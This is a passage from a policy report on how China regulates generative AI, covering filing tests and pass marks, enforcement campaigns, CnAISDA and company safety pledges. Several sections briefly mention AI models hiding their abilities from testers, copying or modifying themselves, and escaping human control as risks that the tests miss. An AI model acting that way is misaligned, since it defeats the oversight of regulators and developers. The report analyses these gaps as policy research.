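| Illegal content | Companies must retrain the model within three months to prevent a repeat | Companies must stop, remove and report it, with no three-month deadline |
| Scope | Unclear whether private, internal use counts | Excludes research and internal use that the public cannot access |
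| Security assessment | Required for all public services | Required for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Users | Companies must verify real names and may not profile users from what they type | Both requirements dropped |
| Penalties | Fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension, with no fines set by the measures themselves |

The CAC also tightened some clauses. The draft required companies to provide only descriptions of their training data and algorithms during an inspection, but the final text required the data and algorithms themselves. The final text also covered foreign services that people in China could use, and made users as well as companies responsible for upholding "Core Socialist Values".

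Scholars held roundtables and published suggested changes to the draft. Baidu, which had released a limited version of its Ernie Bot a month before the draft appeared, quietly lobbied for similar changes, according to Singer and Sheehan. Sun and Zeng write that Xiaomi, SenseTime, three other technology companies and research institutes tied to the MIIT also gave their views. Zhang Linghan, a prominent legal scholar, took the title of her analysis from "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles.

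The final text reflected many of these suggestions, but that does not prove the lobbying caused the changes. China's economy had grown by only 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and the leadership wanted its companies to catch up with OpenAI. The NDRC, the economic planner, signed the final measures immediately after the CAC, which suggests that economic ministries had gained influence over the text. Scholars and companies were asking for changes that powerful officials already wanted, and they won little on political content, where the leadership's position was firm.

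The exclusion of research and internal use is the change that matters most for catastrophic risk. Dropping impossible demands for perfectly accurate data probably did little to reduce safety. Accounts of the drafting describe pressure for lighter duties but no comparable campaign to make companies test for dangerous capabilities. Experts may have less influence now than in 2023. Geopolitechs observed two years later that academics were still debating AI governance intensely, but with limited apparent effect on policy.

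### Zhang's theory of regulatory swings

Angela Zhang, a legal scholar, argues in her book *High Wire* that Chinese technology regulation swings between laxity and crackdown. She explains this with a "dynamic pyramid model", which has three features she lists in Tech Policy Press' *How China Regulates Tech*: hierarchy, volatility and fragility.

Because the Chinese state is hierarchical, regulators follow the leadership's signals. While the leadership favours an industry, regulators hesitate to confront its companies, and problems build up. When the leadership signals alarm, agencies compete to show their zeal and few officials dare to urge restraint, so policy becomes volatile. The system is fragile because a harsh crackdown can frighten investors and damage the economy, which pushes the leadership to relax regulation again.

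Her main case is the crackdown of 2020–22. Xi cancelled the share listing of the payments company Ant Group after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised the government. Regulators then fined Alibaba, which Ma also founded, $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after it listed in New York. By late 2022 the economy was struggling, and the government became more lenient.

In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang says regulators have been lax on AI to give Chinese companies an advantage over American and European ones. If she is right, they will stay lax until an accident or some other shock alarms the leadership, and then overreact. A small accident might trigger a crackdown in time to prevent a larger one, but the crackdown would come too late if the first serious accident involved an open-weight model. Safeguards introduced in a panic might also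 disappear once they began to hurt growth.

Singer and Sheehan also see cycles, but in their account China's leaders loosen control when they feel the country is behind in technology and its economy is weak, and tighten control when they feel it is strong. If they are right, China might regulate its AI developers more strictly as they catch up with American ones, even without an accident. Since early 2025, however, China's AI companies have looked strong while its economy has looked weak, so the two conditions favour opposite policies.

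Both theories explain a handful of swings in one country after the fact, and neither predicts when the next will come. They also concern control in general. The tightening that Singer and Sheehan observed in 2025 involved labels on AI-generated content, digital identity checks and the movements of researchers, so a stricter period would not necessarily bring stricter tests for dangerous capabilities.

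### How CnAISDA was formed

Chinese experts who worry about catastrophic risk have had one clear institutional success, the creation of CnAISDA. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to the Bletchley summit of November 2023, where Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes. In June 2024, several Chinese speakers at a Beijing conference welcomed the idea of a Chinese equivalent. A month later, Party leaders called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", though they did not specify which risks it should cover.

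Several groups then tried to become the national institute. New organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The eventual solution was CnAISDA, a network of existing institutions, which spared the government from choosing between them. It debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit, 15 months after the Bletchley summit.

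Its best-known figures are well connected. Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, has been its main public voice. Xue Lan advises the State Council. Andrew Yao is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. In 2024 Yao told a conference in Shanghai that AI would certainly eliminate humanity if people did nothing about it.

CnAISDA has little capacity. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) report that it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website. Britain's institute, by comparison, had more than 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, test models, but the network has no known power to make a company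 submit a model or delay its release. An NDRC official has confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA, though their exact relationship is unclear.

Geopolitechs predicted in 2025 that a new international organisation proposed by China would replace CnAISDA as the country's main AI safety body. In mid-2026, Asia Society still considered CnAISDA a possible counterpart to the American government's testing centre, but noted that the network did not test models itself. Asia Society also suggested that talks with the United States could push China to concentrate testing in a few stronger institutions.

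Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese articles and Party documents. But the people who can best describe how CnAISDA began are often the experts who wanted it, and they have reason to present it as proof that the government shares their concern. Singer and colleagues think the founders' concern is genuine, but that the government probably supported them mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

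### Slow before a priority, fast after it

Until the leadership makes AI risk a priority, an official who wants to act has to persuade other ministries, some of which exist to promote the industry. An official who tries may lose the argument and make enemies, so waiting is safer. Once AI risk is a priority, an official can win promotion by moving first, and a ministry that objects may look disloyal. Senior leaders are also then more willing to settle disputes between ministries.

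The history of the AI rules roughly fits this pattern. The Party began worrying about news algorithms in 2017, but regulators did not sign the rule on them until the end of 2021. After ChatGPT alarmed the leadership, the CAC and its partners took less than eight months to finish the generative AI measures. They moved faster partly because of political urgency and partly because the CAC could reuse its existing register of algorithms and much of the rule on deepfakes.

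A political priority can speed up action even without detailed orders. The "AI+" campaign to spread AI through the economy began as what Singer and Sheehan call a "policy meme", without a plan assigning duties to ministries. Local governments and state-owned companies still rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models. The general AI law, meanwhile, stalled as the leadership concentrated on growth.

In the earlier invented example, a centralised state had a 0.9 chance of deciding to act once a warning reached its leaders. That may be reasonable for a danger the leaders already consider urgent, but it is too high for one that ministries are still arguing about.

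Much therefore depends on who can explain the danger to Xi. Asia Society expects threat assessments from the CAC to reach the top quickly through Cai Qi. But the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, and the CAC's technical knowledge has been limited. According to Sheehan, company staff reportedly had to use metaphors and simplified language when they first discussed their algorithms with CAC officials. The officials have had several years to learn since then, but they would still find it easier to recognise a forbidden political slogan than signs that a model was hiding its abilities.

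## Enforcement records: what regulators have checked and punished

Chinese regulators examine public chatbots before launch, and in 2025 and 2026 they took thousands of AI products off the internet. Their enforcement records are better evidence than official documents of what they care about in practice. So far the regulators have mostly checked the text, images and video that AI produces for the public, and have given little attention to what a model could help someone do.

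### Taking a chatbot through filing

A company in China that wants to launch a chatbot running on its own model has to file if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly enough to cover almost any chatbot open to the public. An app that only calls a model that has already passed needs just a simpler registration with the local CAC office, according to the CAC notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

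The company first runs its own tests on the chatbot. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) instructed developers to submit a report on these tests when they file. Provincial CAC offices also ask for an application form, the user agreement, the rules for workers who label training data, the list of blocked keywords and the test questions.

The provincial office reviews the documents and tries out the model, then forwards the application to the CAC in Beijing for a final decision. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2024 that officials were testing models from ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and others with batches of questions, and reviewing the models' training data. An employee of one company that failed at first said the reason was unclear, so the company had to ask its competitors what to change. It passed months later, on its second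 attempt.

A company whose filing is approved receives a filing number, which it must display in the product along with the model's name. It also has to keep monitoring what users type, suspend those who repeatedly enter illegal content, and update its blocked keywords every week. Under the national standard, it should repeat the safety assessment in-house when it makes an important upgrade. A company could therefore replace its model with a much more capable one and be the first, and perhaps the only, judge of whether the new model is safe.

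Legal 500 reports that a companion chatbot, which simulates a friend or partner, needs a new safety assessment after a major technical change or when it reaches a size threshold, such as a million registered users. No comparable threshold is based on a model's dangerous capabilities.

### The test and its pass marks

Since November 2025 the main reference for the assessment has been GB/T 45654-2025, the recommended standard that lists 31 risks. Its full text is in State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Developers write their own test questions, but each risk needs a minimum number:

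| Group | Risks | Examples | Questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subverting state power, separatism, promoting terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, beliefs, gender, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, defamation, privacy | 20 |
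| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Serious errors in medical or infrastructure services | 20 |

These minimums add up to 1,130 questions. The full set must contain at least 2,000, so the developer can choose how to distribute the other 870.

The model then has to pass three tests:

| Test | Size of question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | At least 2,000 | At least 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% free of all 31 risks, in both samples |
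| Questions it should refuse | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions it should answer | At least 500 | At least 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The third test prevents developers from passing the second with a model that refuses every sensitive question. The model has to give acceptable answers to questions on topics that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

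Developers must also check their training data. They may not use a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". People then examine at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be clean.

Suppose reviewers find 931 of a hypothetical model's 1,000 answers acceptable, and software accepts 918, so it passes the first test. It also refuses enough of the questions it should refuse, 288 of 300 (96%). But it fails for being too cautious, because it wrongly refuses 24 of the 300 questions it should answer (8%).

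The developer makes the model more willing to answer. It now wrongly refuses nine questions, but it refuses only 283 of the 300 it should refuse, two short of the pass mark. A third version passes, refusing 287 of the questions it should refuse and 13 of those it should answer.

The pass marks count every failure equally, which makes sense for rude or biased answers but not for answers that could help someone kill thousands of people. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 questions checked by people ask for help making a nerve agent, and the model gives working instructions every time. It could still pass as long as no more than 80 of its other 980 answers were unacceptable. If six of the 300 questions it should refuse also concerned nerve agents, it could answer all six, refuse the rest and score 98%.

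The samples are also too small to reveal rare behaviour. If a model did something dangerous in one out of 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 independent questions would have about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing it.

### Hazards and systems outside the test

None of the 31 risks specifically concerns building weapons, hacking or loss of control. The standard does not require test questions about nerve agents, for example, though a careful developer could include them under terrorism, national security or harm to health, and officials could add them to their own tests. The tests judge single answers, so they do not measure whether a novice could make a weapon with the model's help, or whether an AI agent would copy itself to another computer.

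TC260 went slightly further in the 2024 document, telling developers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to AI's possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these dangers, and the main text of the 2025 standard, which companies use to prepare for filing, leaves the passage out. TC260 may have left it out because its Safety Governance Framework covers these subjects in more detail.

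The standard does require some useful technical checks. Developers must regularly look for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, and must monitor attempts to manipulate the model. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in a note to their English version, question how far regulators can enforce the standard's stricter requirements while Chinese companies compete fiercely and update their models quickly. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and MiniMax were among the companies that helped draft the standard.

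Besides the in-house models that the 2023 measures exclude, two kinds of system can escape filing:

- *Services for foreigners:* The rules protect the public in mainland China, so a product sold only abroad falls outside them.
- *Open-weight models:* Filing covers services, and a company that only publishes a model does not clearly provide one. Most large Chinese developers also run a chatbot that has to file, but the filing does not extend to downloaded copies.

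The 2026 measures on ethical review regulate research by requiring companies and universities to set up ethics committees. Some projects also need a review by outside experts. According to Legal 500, this second review applies to systems that strongly influence people's behaviour or health, models that can mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous systems that make decisions where safety is at stake. An agent that controls a chemical plant would probably qualify. A general-purpose model that is good at designing pathogens might not, unless officials classed it as able to mobilise public opinion, which is unrelated to the pathogen risk.

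### How many services have filed

Filing has become routine. By the end of 2025, 748 generative AI services had filed and another 435 apps had registered, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). By 31 October 2026, the totals were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps. The CAC added 133 filed services in September and October, about two a day.

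The system also covers products that run on a user's own device. In September 2026 the CAC listed three such phone services, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, as the Hong Kong news service 經濟通 reported in *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案，適用榮耀、小米、階躍手機* (2026). Under the standard, these products must screen the model's output even when the phone is offline, and download new security settings when it reconnects.

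A separate, older register covers algorithms. The law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026) explains that companies must register algorithms that recommend content or generate synthetic media if those algorithms could influence public opinion. For synthetic media, the duty also applies to firms that supply the technology to others. The CAC lists the registered algorithms in batches that together contain thousands of entries, but without the running totals it gives for generative AI.

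These figures show that the CAC can make an entire industry submit paperwork, which would be valuable if it decided to ask about dangerous capabilities. They also suggest that its reviewers, who approve two services a day, can hardly spend weeks examining each one. Only the handful of companies that build frontier models would need such long reviews, but the filing rules do not give them a separate track.

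### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

The CAC also looks for companies that skip filing or break the rules afterwards. It does much of this work through campaigns called *Qinglang*, meaning "clear and bright". In 2025 it ran one against the misuse of AI, and by June it had reported action against more than 3,500 AI products. A larger campaign began in April 2026.

The first phase dealt mainly with AI products and the companies behind them. As Global Times reported in *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign*, officials looked for unfiled models, weak content filters, missing labels and "data poisoning", in which someone plants false or harmful material in the data an AI system uses. In the second phase they turned to what people were making with AI, including false news, violent videos and impersonations. The CAC's totals, which Xinhua published for the second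 phase, changed accordingly:

| Target | First phase, reported 6 July 2026 | Second phase, reported 2 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, apps and other AI products | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of illegal or harmful content | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |

The first phase removed about six times as many products as had completed filing or registration by October. Many of the removed products were probably small apps and agents made by ordinary users, so the number is weak evidence of how strictly the CAC treats leading developers. The totals also measure only officials' effort. Nobody outside the CAC can tell what share of the offending material remained online, or how many products soon returned under another name.

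Local offices and companies carried out most of the enforcement. Beijing officials combined companies' own checks with patrols and automated screening, and Jiangsu officials opened a channel for complaints. Huawei began checking whether AI products in its app store had the required filings. App store checks are useful because they continue after a campaign ends.

One company's measures addressed something close to a catastrophic hazard. The developer MiniMax detected and blocked attempts to use its AI to write computer viruses and phishing software, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】內地整治AI應用亂象行動首階段處置逾1.4萬款違規AI產品*. The CAC listed this as an example of good practice, but did not announce a penalty for any company that had failed to do the same.

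### ByteDance's missing labels

The best-known case of 2026 concerned the labelling of AI-generated content, which companies have had to mark both visibly and in the file's hidden data since September 2025. On 28 April 2026 the CAC announced that three ByteDance products had not complied: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng AI. ETtoday's *AI短影音亂象叢生！「剪映」遭官方約談* (2026) reports that labels were missing from AI video, special effects and face-swapping.

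Local officials summoned the companies, ordered them to fix the problem, issued warnings and demanded strict treatment of the staff responsible, according to 經濟通. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中整頓AI生成亂象 剪映、貓箱、即夢AI涉違規遭約談* that the financial newspaper Yicai called this the first time regulators had publicly named and punished companies since the labelling rules took effect.

The case is evidence that the CAC will publicly confront one of China's largest AI companies over a rule that has little to do with politics. But the CAC announced no fine or suspension, and the products stayed available. The penalty was mainly embarrassment, along with the threat of harsher punishment.

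Regulators have harsher options. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the amended Cybersecurity Law raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. That is a small sum for ByteDance, so removal from app stores would be a stronger deterrent. The CAC's reports on the 2026 campaign mention fines but give no amounts.

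### Courts, and penalties by type of harm

In September 2025 a Shanghai court imposed the most severe known punishment in this area, sentencing two creators of Alien Chat, a companion app, to prison for producing obscene material for profit. One received four years and the other 18 months, and both appealed. The case shows that developers can face prison for what their model writes in private conversations with users.

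Most other court cases are civil disputes. Legal 500 describes rulings that an AI platform can be partly liable when its users copy the Japanese superhero Ultraman, and that cloning someone's voice without permission violates their rights. In China's first case about a chatbot's false statements, the Hangzhou Internet Court decided that generative AI is a service, not a product, so a company is liable only if it was at fault, for example by not taking reasonable steps to improve accuracy.

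After a catastrophe, victims' families might have to show what precautions a reasonable developer would have taken. A binding standard on dangerous capabilities would make that easier. No court has yet had to decide such a case. Compensation would also be of limited use if an AI system had killed thousands of people.

The table below sorts the public record by type of harm. Most cases involving accounts come from the second phase of the 2026 campaign.

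| Harm | Examples | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| Political content | No clear AI case in the campaign's published examples | None published; filing screens for it before launch |
| Fraud and falsehood | Fake disaster scenes; AI-generated presenters who misled elderly shoppers; businesses that falsely used DeepSeek's name | Action against accounts; findings of unfair competition |
| Harm to minors | Videos of pregnant or fighting children; AI agents with sexual content | Action against accounts; warnings, fines, removal or closure for services that refused to change |
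| Privacy and likeness | Face-swaps and cloned voices of public figures; face-swapping apps | Action against accounts; court rulings against the users of the data |
| Missing labels | Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI | Summons, orders to correct, warnings, discipline of staff |
| Catastrophic hazard | None | None |

The first row is empty because Chinese developers filter out political content before launch, knowing they would otherwise fail the test. Police and other agencies also pursue people who post such content. The last row is empty for a different reason, since filing does not specifically check for catastrophic hazards. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have penalised a developer, or blocked its model, because the model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

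Regulators sometimes press companies without imposing a formal penalty. In September 2026 they told the developers of four leading chatbots (Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie) to inspect their products and get better at blocking content harmful to minors, according to 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026). Since July, a binding rule has also forbidden companies to offer minors virtual partners or family members, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. The newsletter notes that the final rule was otherwise gentler on companies than the draft. For example, the draft required a human to take over when a user seemed suicidal, while the final version requires "necessary intervention measures".

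### Why campaigns suit visible content

Chinese authorities have long used campaign enforcement, in which officials concentrate on one problem for a short time instead of inspecting steadily. This approach suits a government with many rules and too few inspectors. They have applied it to crime, pollution, unsafe mines and the internet. The leadership or a ministry names a target, and local offices set up special teams. Companies inspect themselves before the officials arrive. After a few months the ministry announces totals and a few typical cases as a warning to others, then moves on to another problem.

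Visible content is a good target for regulators because users can report it, software can find similar items, and officials can count what they remove. In a parallel campaign on short videos, the CAC required creators from May 2026 to label staged stories, whether or not they used AI. One account, for example, had invented a food courier who turned out to be somebody's long-lost daughter. Within about two months, platforms had removed 241,000 videos and added or corrected labels more than 1.27 million times, according to TMTPost's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026).

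Partial enforcement is more useful against content such as fake disaster videos, where removing 90% prevents most of the harm, than against models that could help someone make a pathogen. If officials find nine out of ten such models, the tenth could still cause a catastrophe, especially if anyone can download it.

Rare hazards are hard to fit into a campaign in other ways too:

- *Timing:* Companies release models throughout the year. A campaign that lasted three months would cover only about a quarter of the releases.
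- *Detection:* Users cannot report a dangerous ability they have never seen, and a keyword search will not find it. Specialists may need weeks of access to a model.
- *Results:* An official who examines ten models and finds nothing has no impressive total to report, even if the work was excellent.

Numerical targets can also distort enforcement, as the ceilings on accidental deaths did. An office that had to report removals might pursue thousands of trivial apps and leave one difficult case alone.

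A campaign could still help at the start. Because there are so few frontier developers, the CAC could order all of them to submit their most capable models, including those in internal use, for a one-off examination, which would reveal what the companies have. Permanent testing would have to follow to keep the public protected, because each new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked.

### Tools waiting to be redirected, or a choice about priorities

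One interpretation of the gap is that China has built strong enforcement tools but has not yet used them against catastrophic risk. Companies already submit their models before launch, app stores check for filing numbers, and local offices can remove thousands of products within months. During the 2026 campaign, officials had nine open-source datasets taken down, so they can also reach material that developers share with one another. TC260 could add weapons and loss of control to the standard's list of risks, require a separate pass mark for them, and use the existing procedure to enforce it. This would not need a new law, because the standard is only a recommendation.

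The optimistic interpretation is right about legal reach but understates how much would have to change. A reviewer with a list of forbidden subjects can judge an answer about Tiananmen Square, but it takes a biologist, and perhaps an experiment, to judge whether a model's laboratory advice would help a novice. Officials would also need access to in-house models. Removing a widely copied model would be harder than removing nine datasets from Chinese websites.

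On the other interpretation, regulators enforce what the Party values, and catastrophic risk is not yet a high priority. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes information control as a core design requirement of China's AI rules. The filing standard gives this view some support. Developers must prepare at least 200 blocked keywords for each risk in the group on socialist values, at least 100 for each kind of discrimination and none for the other groups, and the public version does not require them to involve a biologist.

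The timing of the 2026 campaign supports the same conclusion. The CAC published its second-phase results the day after a senior CAC official warned about frontier models that attack real systems. The results listed altered versions of classic novels, fake celebrities and disturbing cartoons, but no dangerous models. The CAC promised to keep watching for new risks from AI-generated content. But the phase had been planned before the summer's incidents, so it may be too early to expect a change.

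Regulators have also used penalties to protect children, elderly shoppers and people whose faces were copied, which goes well beyond protecting the Party's hold on power. This fits a broader version of the second interpretation, in which the Party values social order and responds to harms that the public can see and complain about. Catastrophic risk produces few complaints because it has not yet produced any victims.

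Under both interpretations, enforcement would change if the leadership made catastrophic risk a priority. They differ over how likely that is before a disaster. Labels and content filters cost companies fairly little, and the CAC has kept approving new services at a growing rate while enforcing both. A serious test for dangerous capabilities might delay China's best models for months while American competitors moved ahead. The record contains no case in which regulators accepted a setback of that kind to prevent a catastrophe, so it is much stronger evidence that they could redirect their tools than that they would.

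### Control without a public record

Much of China's regulation takes place in private. A company may change its product after a phone call or a meeting, and neither side has a reason to announce it. There are some signs of this in the CAC's own reports. During the 2026 campaign, Zhejiang officials advised major platforms individually on compliance, and Guangdong officials pressed the makers of several apps to correct violations. Xinhua does not name the companies or describe most of the problems.

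Even less is public about filing decisions. The CAC lists the services it approves, but not those it rejects or why. If officials had refused a model because it gave useful advice on making pathogens, outsiders would see only that its launch was late.

The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that regulators are not privately restraining dangerous models. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that they are, and that such action would have a 20% chance of becoming public. Seeing no public case should lower the observer's estimate only to about 44% (0.4 ÷ 0.9).

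The lack of written criteria is stronger evidence than the lack of penalties. Companies need to know what a test covers to prepare for it, and the filing standard describes in detail how to test for discrimination and political content. Officials could still give the few frontier developers extra, unpublished requirements. If they do, Chinese models should refuse requests for help with weapons about as reliably as they refuse forbidden political questions, and outside researchers can test whether they do.

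## Tests of companies and models: whether safety practice matches the pledges

Chinese developers have promised in writing to look for serious dangers in their models before releasing them. Outsiders can compare these promises with what the companies publish and can test the open-weight models.

### What the companies promised

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among them, though two more, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined later. The signatories agreed to publish a safety framework and define the level at which a risk would become intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. In 2025 Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments and that compliance among the others was patchy.

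In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed a domestic set of commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China, which works closely with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, have "red teams" attack their models, protect their data and infrastructure, disclose more about their models and safety measures, and support research on frontier risks. But they did not have to name a level of danger at which they would stop, so a company could keep every promise and still release a model it knew to be dangerous.

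The alliance has since gathered more signatures, and all of the pledges are voluntary. Elmgren and colleagues note that DeepSeek did not sign a second round of commitments in 2025. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 companies signed commitments on the safety of AI agents in February 2026.

### Four things to check

Four items in the pledges, or in the practice of the leading American companies, are specific enough for an outsider to check. This was the position in late 2026:

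| Check | Chinese developers | American developers |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities before release | Zhipu and Moonshot have reported tests of hacking ability | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have reported tests for several dangers |
| Results published by launch | Rare | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for some major models |
| Frontier safety policy | No complete policy publicly known | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI |
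| Testing by outsiders | Zhipu gave security partners early access; ByteDance plans outside evaluation | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, with doubts about the testers' independence |

The most extensive count of published safety results comes from SemiAnalysis, an American technology research firm. It reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. The firm found safety results tied to the specific model for 31 of them (3.6%), and only nine (1.1%) had those results available by launch.

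These percentages probably make the companies look more negligent than they are. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), SemiAnalysis did not credit other sizes and versions of a model with the main model's results, and 116 of the 857 were research models. Many also came out before the companies had made any pledges. SemiAnalysis warned against using the figures to rank companies by safety, and stressed that a company might have run tests without publishing them. It also gave no comparable figure for American developers, so the study doesn't show how unusual 3.6% is.

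Another of its findings, which depends less on how one counts releases, is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

Arab 48 reports that a public DeepSeek document mentions safety evaluations, simulated attacks and internal systems for managing risk. Outsiders can't check the testing from this description, because it gives no results that they could match to a release. DeepSeek did publish detailed safety results for its R1 model in *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model.

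Frontier safety policies are easier to check, since a company either publishes one or does not. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they typically include tests before deployment, during training and after deployment, along with internal and external oversight of whether the company follows its own policy. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had such a policy by late 2025. METR's collection at that time included no Chinese company, though Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, had published a similar framework.

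American companies have written safety policies but have loosened them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or dropping promises to pause development near a danger threshold. Outsiders can at least notice when a company abandons a written policy, which they can't do for DeepSeek because it never said at what point it would stop.

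Outside testing is weak in both countries. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The reviewers credited Zhipu and the American company xAI with disclosing more about how they assess risk, but judged that outside reviews across the industry were "far from independent" and covered too few dangers.

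### Zhipu, Moonshot and ByteDance in 2026

Three Chinese companies announced new safety measures within about ten weeks of one another.

Zhipu trained its GLM-5.3 model specifically to find software vulnerabilities. On 14 August 2026 it said it would withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. During that time, only selected security partners could use the model, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhipu ran the test itself with no time limit on tasks, according to the *GLM-5.3* model card, so the ranking could change under other conditions.

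The two-week delay gave defenders a head start. Zhipu claims that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some of them in the Linux kernel, which runs much of the world's computing. If maintainers repair the flaws before attackers get the model, the delay will have helped. Two weeks may be too short for software that runs on power grids and in hospitals, where operators often install repairs slowly. Zhipu admitted that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Zhipu's temporary limits with the lasting restrictions that OpenAI and Anthropic place on access to their models' hacking abilities.

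In October 2026 Moonshot said it had removed material related to cyberattacks from the data and exercises it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company had verified the results. The restricted model still performed better than its predecessor, so the measures only slowed the growth of the danger.

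Moonshot said it did not want to release open weights that would advance the world's best hacking ability. This rule sets no fixed limit, because Moonshot can publish a stronger model each time a competitor releases one. The company also had a commercial reason to act, since the government had proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware a week earlier. Official pressure and real concern could both have contributed to its decision.

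In an internal email in October, ByteDance's AI research unit, Seed, announced a separate department for preparedness and alignment (making a model act as people intend). Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门* (2026) reports that the department's head, Yan Lin, answers directly to the head of Seed, and that its work includes preventing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Chinese developers had mostly left such work to the staff responsible for general compliance with security rules. The tests required for filing would have given those staff little reason to study pathogens.

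The department started by recruiting ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose. The News International's *China’s ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive* adds that Seed promised the department computing power comparable to that of teams building frontier models, and said it would seek independent validation. If ByteDance keeps its promise about computing power, the department could run serious tests. Neither report mentions the department having any authority to stop a release.

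### The same grades for Chinese and American companies

FLI's index allows a direct comparison between countries, since its reviewers apply the same criteria to every company. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. These are some of the grades in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), where the overall score runs from 0 to 4.3:

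| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Zhipu | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D |
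| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | France | F (0.33) | F | F | F | D- |

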